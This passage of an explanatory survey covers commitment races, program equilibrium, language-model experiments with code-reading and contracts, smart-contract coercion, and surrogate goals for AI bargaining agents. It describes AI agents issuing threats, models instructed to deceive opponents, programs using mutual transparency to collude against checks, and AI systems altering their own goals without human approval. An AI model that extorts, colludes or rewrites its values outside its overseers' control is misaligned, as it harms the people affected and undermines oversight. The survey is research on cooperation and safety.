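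If attempts to commit never fail, a player whose opponent tries gets −1 by also trying and 0 by not trying, so the game is like Chicken. In two equilibria, one player commits and takes everything while the other gives way. In a third, each tries 98% of the time, and they clash in 96% of games. If the device is slightly unreliable, the two peaceful equilibria disappear, because the player who would have given way has a reason to try in case the opponent's attempt fails.

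These results assume that a committed player cannot yield at all. The economist Rasmusen instead lets players choose how tough to be, and the tougher they are, the more likely bargaining is to break down. The player with the larger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the two towards an equal split.

### Commitment races

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the players commit at the same time. A player who saw the other's commitment first would give way, so each would prefer to commit before looking. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the consequences of this incentive in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

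He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about, even if someone created those options maliciously. Such an agent is a bully because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and a coward because it gives in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of these agents meet, the one that committed first can largely control the other.

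An agent commits "first" if it knows little about the other's commitments when it makes its own, even if the other committed earlier. If a rival bound itself last year, an agent that binds itself today will give way only if it has learnt about the rival. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it is still ignorant, but ignorance also makes commitments go wrong. Adopting an updateless policy is an extreme case, because it amounts to making many commitments at once.

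An example shows why both sides might hurry. Suppose two agents will split 100 equally if both study their situation first. If only one studies, the other can adopt a hasty rule for dealing with others and get 70, leaving 30 for the one still studying. If both adopt hasty rules, the rules conflict with probability *k* and both get nothing; otherwise each gets 50. When *k* is below 0.4, hurrying is better whatever the other agent does, because 50(1 − *k*) is above 30. If *k* is 0.3, for example, both hurry and average 35 instead of the 50 they would get by studying first. When *k* is above 0.4, an agent that expects the other to hurry does better to study first.

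In Kokotajlo's main example, two agents each think about game theory for a while and then bind themselves to resist and punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash solution, and the other to any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than if they disagreed. This can conflict with the Nash solution. Suppose the payoffs can add up to at most 100, the second agent can get at most 50, and both get 0 if they disagree. The Nash solution is 50 each, because that gives the largest product of the payoffs, 2,500. The first agent could get at most 100, twice the second's maximum, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent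 twice as much as the second, or about 66.7 and 33.3.

If each agent insists on the standard that favours it, the first demands 66.7 and the second 50. The demands total 116.7, and both get nothing. If each had insisted on the standard that favours the other, the demands would have totalled only 83.3. Both standards are reasonable, and neither agent set out to extort anything. Each thinks the other's demand is 16.7 too high and refuses it, as an extortion victim does when it has committed to refusing.

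One objection is that agents clever enough to bind themselves would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all like to think longer, but each gains by thinking less. Another objection is that people seldom get into such fights. He replies that people are bad at binding themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how that would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. An AI system might be able to make such commitments by changing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less of a reputation to protect.

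Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem, though in a note added in 2020 he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about. His argument is weaker if many agents don't give in. In the extortion game, a bound adversary profits only if the probability that the victim pays is above 3/8, so an agent that expects most others to refuse has no reason to race to threaten them. It might still want to commit early to refusing threats itself, and the example of the two standards shows that refusals can conflict too.

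### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The commitments so far have mostly been to fixed demands. A player could instead promise to accept half if the other player has made the same promise. Conditional commitments like this can be circular. If one player commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet found a way round this in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). Each player chooses from a list of commitment devices, designed so that any two devices together settle what both players do. Either player can also ignore the devices and play the original game. In two-player games, every pair of average payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating their moves results from some equilibrium in the choice of devices, provided that neither player gets less than the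 other could hold them down to.

In the extortion game, a determined adversary can hold the victim down to −6 but no lower, since the victim can always pay. The victim can hold the adversary down to 0, since the adversary can always stay silent. The theorem therefore allows full extortion, at (−6, 5), no extortion, at (0, 0), and everything between them, such as an even chance of each. Conditional commitments make many bargains possible but do not determine which one the players will reach.

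Both players can bind themselves by submitting computer programs that read each other. Each program receives the other as input and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, though *Math for AI safety* (2026) also credits earlier work by Howard. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines two programs as being in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The following program works in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

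```
if opponent_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

This program is fragile because if one player adds a space or renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both defect. A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. When two copies meet, each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on without end. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that both cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. Their argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result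 in logic. Roughly, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The programs meet this condition because each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that programs of this kind can sustain the same wide range of outcomes as the commitment devices, but are difficult to put into practice. The programs have to see each other's full code, and a player has to be sure that the code shown is the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that get only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread. They treat this as a warning, because programs that are supposed to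 check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

### Language models that read code and sign contracts

Until recently, research on such programs was almost entirely theoretical, because people had to write and analyse each one by hand. Language models can write them quickly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models understand other players' programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code.

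That is well above the two-thirds accuracy at which being trustworthy becomes worthwhile in the earlier example with the same payoffs. But an unscrupulous adversary might write its program to mislead a reader, and most of these strategies were not written to do that.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten rounds, and each copy could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated the spread of successful types, both the honest and the deceptive types could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the type told simply to maximise its payoff took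 over.

These results provide less evidence about program equilibrium than they might seem to, because the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when their authors were mainly adapting to what had happened before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs settled on simple rules that reward cooperation and punish defection, which work through repetition and don't require reading any code.

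Contracts are another way to make conditional commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3. The defector then gets 2 instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with other arrangements. They tested five language models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. In four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, played once and without any such arrangement, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

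| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with a detailed record of past play | 23% |
| New partners, with a simpler record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that moves for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% |

The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Repeated play, mediators and contracts all brought cooperation close to 100% when the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common. Tewolde and colleagues proved that every arrangement in the table except the simpler record can support full cooperation among players who choose rationally at every point. For arrangements with several rounds, this requires that play be likely enough to continue. The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, including one in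 which everyone rejects the contract and defects.

The contracts also did not benefit all models equally, and some models were better than others at taking advantage of their partners. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of what it would have got from full cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 45%.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts in a board game. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares and pay for each square with a chip of its colour. One player starts with almost all red chips and the other with almost all blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to pay for the other's later moves in return for help now, but can break the promise after receiving that help.

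In some versions, the players could first negotiate a binding contract. One type of contract transferred chips automatically, and a player who had promised chips but had none left scored zero. Another was written in ordinary language, and a separate model decided whether it covered each move. Wyse and colleagues found that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does.

The experiment also included boards on which one player could finish alone and the other needed help, and the models did poorly on these without contracts. These boards are the most like extortion, because one side has much more to lose from disagreement. But each model always played against a copy of itself, so the results don't show how well a contract protects a player from a more skilful or ruthless partner.

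### Coercion through self-executing contracts

If contracts can enforce cooperation, they can also enforce threats. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to. Its main application is smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, which is a public record kept by many computers. Once deployed, a smart contract runs without its creator's control, and anyone can read it.

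In one of their examples, a player deploys a program that will start a nuclear war, destroying both sides, unless another player gives her a coin. He hands over the coin, just as the victim pays a bound adversary in the extortion game.

One side can also make its threat depend on what the other side commits to. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letter and has already ordered an attack if it calls for retaliation. A new prime minister would then either bring on the attack by ordering retaliation or leave the country without a deterrent by forbidding it. If the prime minister could commit first, the enemy would face the same problem.

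A more practical example is an escrow contract, which holds a buyer's money until a sale is complete. The buyer and seller each also put down a deposit. The seller sends a digital item, and the buyer either accepts it or disputes it. If the buyer disputes it, the contract checks the item automatically, and whoever was in the wrong loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 30. Without further commitments, the seller sends the right item, the buyer accepts it, and the buyer gains 40.

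But the seller can first deploy a program that sends the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the delivery. If the buyer refuses, he gets his money back and gains nothing, while the seller loses her deposit. If he commits, he receives the right item, wrongly disputes it and loses his deposit, but still ends up 10 ahead, so he complies.

The seller gets 60 in either case, so she has to want to hurt the buyer slightly for its own sake, and an unscrupulous adversary would have no reason to attack. But one that could also collect a side payment might use the same threat to demand money. The attack works only because the buyer can make binding commitments too. If he could not bind himself to dispute the item, the seller could not demand that commitment before sending it. Schelling gives a similar example of a player who would be safe from threats if he could not commit.

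In this simplified version, the buyer would refuse if the deposit were more than 40, but in the full version the seller has another threat that works whatever the deposit. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack fails against a different escrow contract, which sends disputes to an outside judge who is occasionally wrong. A seller who forced a false dispute might lose it, so she does better by trading honestly.

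A third party can sometimes protect a victim. In another of their games, one player's threat against a second works only because a third would later make a choice that hurts the second. If the third player can commit first, he can promise to choose differently whenever the threat is made, and the first player no longer gains by making it. If he commits last, he can't help, because the threat is already in place and he would only be binding himself to a choice that is worse for him.

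Designers could try to use only contracts that resist such attacks. Whether a contract does can be checked efficiently for two-player games in which both players can see all earlier moves. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that checking is intractable in general, meaning that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large games. They also show that a game that is safe when a certain number of players can make these commitments is still safe when fewer can.

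### Proposed remedies

A delay before commitments bind can reduce accidental clashes. Suppose a driver playing Chicken announces that she will go straight, and a second later the other driver, who hasn't seen her announcement, announces the same. Neither announcement binds for a minute. During that time, he can make his final decision depend on hers, for example by withdrawing his announcement if she doesn't withdraw hers. The rules don't let her make her decision depend on his, so he has a safe way out and she has less reason to fear a crash.

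This works only if neither driver can prove a final decision early, or they would race to do that instead. The drivers therefore submit sealed decisions, and anyone who learns one before the deadline can cancel the commitment.

In the extortion game, a delay could prevent the worst outcome, in which the adversary and the victim each bind themselves without knowing that the other is doing the same. But if the adversary announced first, the victim would still do best to withdraw and pay, so the result would be no fairer and both sides would still want to announce first.

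Everyone would also have to make their commitments within the same system. An adversary that could bind itself elsewhere would ignore the delay, and one that already had an advantage would have little reason to give it up. Even within the system, a driver who announced second might go straight to build a reputation for never yielding.

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues instead that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent can usually wait to commit until just before it looks at the other side's commitment. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes about what would be fair. If both sides do this, their demands should be nearly compatible, and each can also commit to punishing any overlap in proportion to its size.

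In the essay's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end with 47%, whereas both would get nothing if any overlap in their demands led to war.

Without the second part of the punishment, someone who demanded 70% from an opponent demanding 51% would still end with 49%, the same as if he had demanded only 49%. The second part reduces his share to 28% and his opponent's to 9%. But the punishments grow quickly. If both sides demand 60%, each ends with 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, nothing is left. Applied to Kokotajlo's two fairness standards, the same rule would leave the agents with about 33.3 and 16.7. This is better than war, but each would have done better still by accepting the other's standard.

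The essay first presented this as a solution, then reported what may be a fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception to its policy by giving way to anyone who had bound themselves without knowing about the exception. This would spare the agent some fights and could not encourage new threats, since it applies only to people who did not know about it. But if agents make such exceptions, blindly committing to a large demand becomes worthwhile after all, and the race starts again. The essay still suggests that the graded punishments might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

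In the comments on the essay, another writer argues that agents should refuse even an opponent that can no longer change its mind. The refusal is meant to deter the earlier decision to become so stubborn, which fewer agents will make if they expect to be refused. The essayist accepts that this may be a better explanation of how races could end fairly, but is unsure whether they do end fairly. As with the updateless victim facing stubborn adversaries, the outcome depends on how many opponents became stubborn only because they expected others to give way.

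## Can an agent change its goals so that threats do less harm?

An agent that comes to hate giving in to threats, as an angry victim does, hopes to deter them entirely. A surrogate goal is meant only to make threats less harmful. The agent stays as willing to give in as before, but it also starts to care about something that doesn't matter to its principal, the person it acts for. An adversary can then threaten that thing instead, and if the agent refuses and the adversary carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing.

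Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes herself so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

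Baumann chose such an odd object because it almost never occurs naturally, so the new goal hardly affects the rest of Alice's life. She could instead mind only spheres created to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade. People can't easily give themselves goals like this, and Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for AI systems.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler surrogate in the extortion game, in which the adversary burns its own money.

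1. Before any threat, the principal gives the agent a new goal, which is to prevent the adversary from burning 2 of its own money. The agent minds this as much as it minds the real harm of 10.
2. The adversary checks that the agent really has this goal.
3. The adversary binds itself to burn the money if the agent refuses to pay. Doing the real harm would also have cost it 2, on top of the 1 it spends on making any threat.
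4. The agent responds just as it would have responded to a threat of real harm.

Suppose the agent refuses a quarter of threats, perhaps because it sometimes mistakes a bound adversary for a bluffer. The principal then loses 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7 on average if the adversary threatens the real harm, but only 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 if the adversary threatens to burn money. The adversary gains 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 3 = 3 on average in both cases.

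If the agent were instead bound to refuse, and the adversary knew it, a threat would gain the adversary nothing, and the principal would lose nothing rather than 4.5. But Baumann worries that adversaries might punish people who bind themselves this way, to deter others, and would do it by harming something their victims really care about. A surrogate goal that leaves the adversary's gains unchanged gives it no reason to punish anyone for adopting it. Baumann suggests adopting one before trying any tougher measure, so that adversaries would aim punishments, as well as threats, at the surrogate.

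### Improvements that need no forecast

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who have representatives play a game for them. They look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the representatives' instructions that are sure to be Pareto improvements however the representatives would otherwise have played.

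In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil, and both fear a war if neither gives way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a remedy for a similar dispute. The two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they hold a lottery instead of fighting, and each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They have to agree on who would probably have won, but not on whether the talks would have failed or who would have given way.

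A surrogate goal in the extortion game has the same property, because the principal doesn't need to know how often the agent will refuse.

| Share of threats refused | Principal's loss, real harm threatened | Principal's loss, burning threatened | Adversary's gain in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| A quarter | 7 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Half | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The principal could instead offer the adversary a fixed sum to go away, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the right sum depends on what the adversary would otherwise gain. An adversary that expects the agent to refuse half of its threats might accept slightly more than 1, while one that expects no refusals would want at least 5.

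*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding produces a larger total than any other outcome, so both players could gain if the second conceded and they shared the proceeds.

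The players therefore agree to play with tokens. They first commit to what they will do for each pair of tokens. Then each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. For example, if the first player wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of its 8. If both wrote "dare", they draw lots to decide whether both dare or both swerve in the real game.

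| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff with tokens is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so each player faces the same trade-off as before. In both games, daring is the better choice if the other player is less than one-sixth likely to dare. If the players choose as they would have in the original game, nobody is worse off with tokens, whatever those choices are.

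An agreement to toss a coin over who dares would be harder to reach, because it would give each player 3 on average and a player who expected to win 5 would reject it. The token game avoids three problems that Sauerberg and Oesterheld note: it may be unclear how a game would otherwise go, the players may both expect to win, and they have reason to exaggerate their confidence when bargaining.

It depends on the assumptions that players never choose a move that is always worse for them than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second is less certain for people, who might dare more often just because a crash no longer looks terrible. A game may also have no safe Pareto improvement, and Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that finding one can be computationally very hard. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, letting players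 pay each other made these improvements much more common and more valuable.

### Would both sides accept the change?

A change that benefits both sides may still look risky to accept, because a player willing to soften a conflict may invite tougher demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied this problem for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player can add a renegotiation step to its program. The programs first work out what would happen without it. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as they would have without the step.

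In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first assistant's principal gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second's gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each principal 1, and without agreement they get nothing. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting. With renegotiation, both can still insist, but they then fall back on slot 3.

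DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player will prefer to include some renegotiation step if it is certain that the other won't punish it for doing so, and if it renegotiates whenever it expects to do equally well either way. Under similar assumptions, each player can also guarantee itself at least the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the meeting example that is 1 each, as in slot 3. This fallback doesn't reward toughness, because the tough player does no better than if the other had given in completely.

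The guarantee is most useful when conflict is worse than surrender. It doesn't help in the number game, where two players who both write 9 get nothing, because a player who surrendered completely would also get nothing. In the extortion game, nothing is wasted if the adversary makes no threat, which gives the victim and the adversary (0, 0), or if the victim pays, which gives them (−6, 5). The guarantee would be −6 for the victim and 0 for the adversary, instead of the −10 and −3 they get from conflict.

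But an adversary that can't end up with less than 0 has nothing to lose by making a threat, so it might threaten victims it would otherwise have left alone. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) discusses this sort of problem. If people expect conflict to be less harmful, they may demand more, as people with insurance may take more risks. The other side will therefore accept a safe Pareto improvement only if accepting it doesn't lead to higher demands.

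DiGiovanni describes two ways to make this condition precise. Under the first, an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. Under the second, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% of a pie meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would not take part. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

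An agent that uses a surrogate goal probably has to adopt it before making any other bargaining commitments. A principal who first made refusals harmless, and then decided how often the agent should refuse, would want it to refuse every time. An adversary that saw this would go back to threatening the real harm. If the surrogate goal is to stop the adversary from burning money, an agent that already has this goal when it sets its policy would lose by its own standards whenever the money was burned, so it would be less tempted to refuse.

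DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that early mistakes might prevent this. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If nobody were left to give approval during a war between AI systems, that system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The centre plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that would rule out these improvements. It also plans to study when agents would accept them and to prepare for AI systems to help with the research.

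### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a real threat. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the version with a real threat, ScamCo says it will spread damaging rumours about him if he refuses, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model must decide whether he should give in.

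The researchers compared four methods.

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered real ones.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as the matching real threat, and respond to the rewritten version. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model had no sign that the original threat was harmless.
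- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

To measure success, they used 20 answers per threat to estimate the chance that a model gave in to each real threat before the change and to the matching surrogate threat after it. They squared the difference between the two estimates, averaged it over the scenarios, and corrected for the error from small samples. For example, if a model gave in to a real threat 75% of the time and to its surrogate 65% of the time, the squared difference would be 0.01. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

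Another test measured whether models had started to care about burning money when nobody was making a threat. It used 1,216 other scenarios, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. A good method should not change how models respond to these scenarios.

| Method | How closely responses to surrogate threats matched | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
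| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5 points |
| Single prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to real threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The single prompt did badly on real threats. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of the ability tests, apparently because the model more often refused to answer, but did not affect GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step procedure overall, because with it the model answers normally unless it detects a surrogate threat.

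In the extortion game, even a small mismatch could matter. If the agent pays 72% of the time when threatened with burning and 75% when threatened with real harm, the adversary gains 2.76 from a surrogate threat and 3 from a real one, so it will choose the real one unless the surrogate is cheaper to carry out. Burning about 1.1 instead of 2 would make up the difference.

The evidence for fine-tuning comes from one old model, GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained in April 2024 on 69 of the scenarios and tested on the other 32. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiments therefore don't cleanly compare the two best methods on the same model, and the results may not hold for current models.

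Some models refused every threat in early trials, which would have made the task trivial, since an agent that always refuses already treats both kinds of threat alike. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in when a threat was credible and damaging enough. Other models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones until the researchers instructed them not to. The experiments tested only how the target responded, so no adversary had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make.

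### What if the adversary doesn't cooperate?

An adversary that doubts the new goal may go back to threatening the real harm. Suppose it is 90% sure that the goal is real, and thinks an agent that was faking would refuse every surrogate threat. It expects payment 67.5% of the time and gains an average of 2.4 from a surrogate threat, compared with 3 from a real one. DiGiovanni suggests compensating the adversary by making the surrogate threat cheaper. Here, the money it has to burn would need to fall from 2 to about 0.15. If the adversary were less than about 89% sure, even a surrogate threat that cost nothing to carry out would be less attractive than the real one.

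Once Alice has her new goal, she also has a reason to hide it, because Bob will threaten to make spheres if he finds out. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. An adversary might be able to check an AI system's goal by running a faithful simulation of the system, or the developers could build the goal in from the start. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that an AI system will usually change its own goals only if others can at least partly see those goals, it cares how others treat it, and it expects the change to serve its old goals.

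An adversary that fully believes in the surrogate may still be indifferent between threatening it and threatening real harm, since it gains 3 either way. The principal could break the tie by having the agent resist real threats slightly more. If the agent refused 30% of them, the adversary would gain only 2.6 from making one. But if the adversary ignored the surrogate and threatened real harm anyway, the principal would then lose 7.2 on average instead of 7. Making the surrogate threat slightly easier to make would avoid this problem, but the adversary would gain a little more.

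Choosing a suitable surrogate is harder when adversaries differ. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a threatener may know how much it would lose by carrying out a threat when the agent does not. Suppose some adversaries would lose 1 by carrying out the real harm and others would lose 3. If they would lose 2 by carrying out the surrogate harm, only the second group will switch to it. If they would lose slightly less than 1, both groups would switch, but the second group would gain about 3.25 on average from a surrogate threat, compared with 2.75 from a real one.

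Threats may also be more frequent if they are legal or easier to carry out. Someone who wouldn't risk prison by threatening to burn down a shop might threaten to burn banknotes. In the example where the agent refuses a quarter of threats, the surrogate reduces the principal's loss from 7 to 4.5 per threat, so the principal is worse off overall if the surrogate increases the number of threats by more than about 56%. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that is as difficult to threaten as the original goal, and stays that way as circumstances change.

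An adversary may ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence, or because the real threat puts pressure on several people at once. If Alice's relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, a threat to create the sphere she objects to puts pressure only on her, while a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. Bob might also threaten both her life and the sphere to make his threat bigger. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as objecting more to larger spheres, so that Bob can make a bigger threat without threatening her life. If the agent hasn't changed how it responds to real threats, an adversary that ignores the surrogate goal leaves the principal no worse off than before. If half of adversaries ignored it, the principal would lose 5.75 on average.

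The agent might also undo the change. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect them as she once had to protect her life, so she might adopt another surrogate or remove the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann thinks Alice could also come to value keeping her new goals, though he admits that this might stop her from changing them later for a good reason. An updateless agent could avoid the problem by following a policy of treating surrogate threats as real, without changing what it wants.

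Finally, an agent that can convincingly adopt a surrogate goal could perhaps make itself refuse all threats instead. An AI system in a story by Miller and colleagues does this by making itself suffer enormously if it ever gives in to blackmail. Oesterheld calls this kind of problem a gap in the justification for surrogate goals, because the goal improves on what the agent would have done by default, but something else might be better still. In the extortion game, an agent bound to refuse loses 10*q* on average, where *q* is the chance that an adversary threatens it anyway and does the harm. An agent that has the surrogate goal and refuses a quarter of threats loses 4.5 on average if every adversary makes a surrogate threat. Binding the agent to refuse is therefore better for the principal only when *q* is below 0.45.
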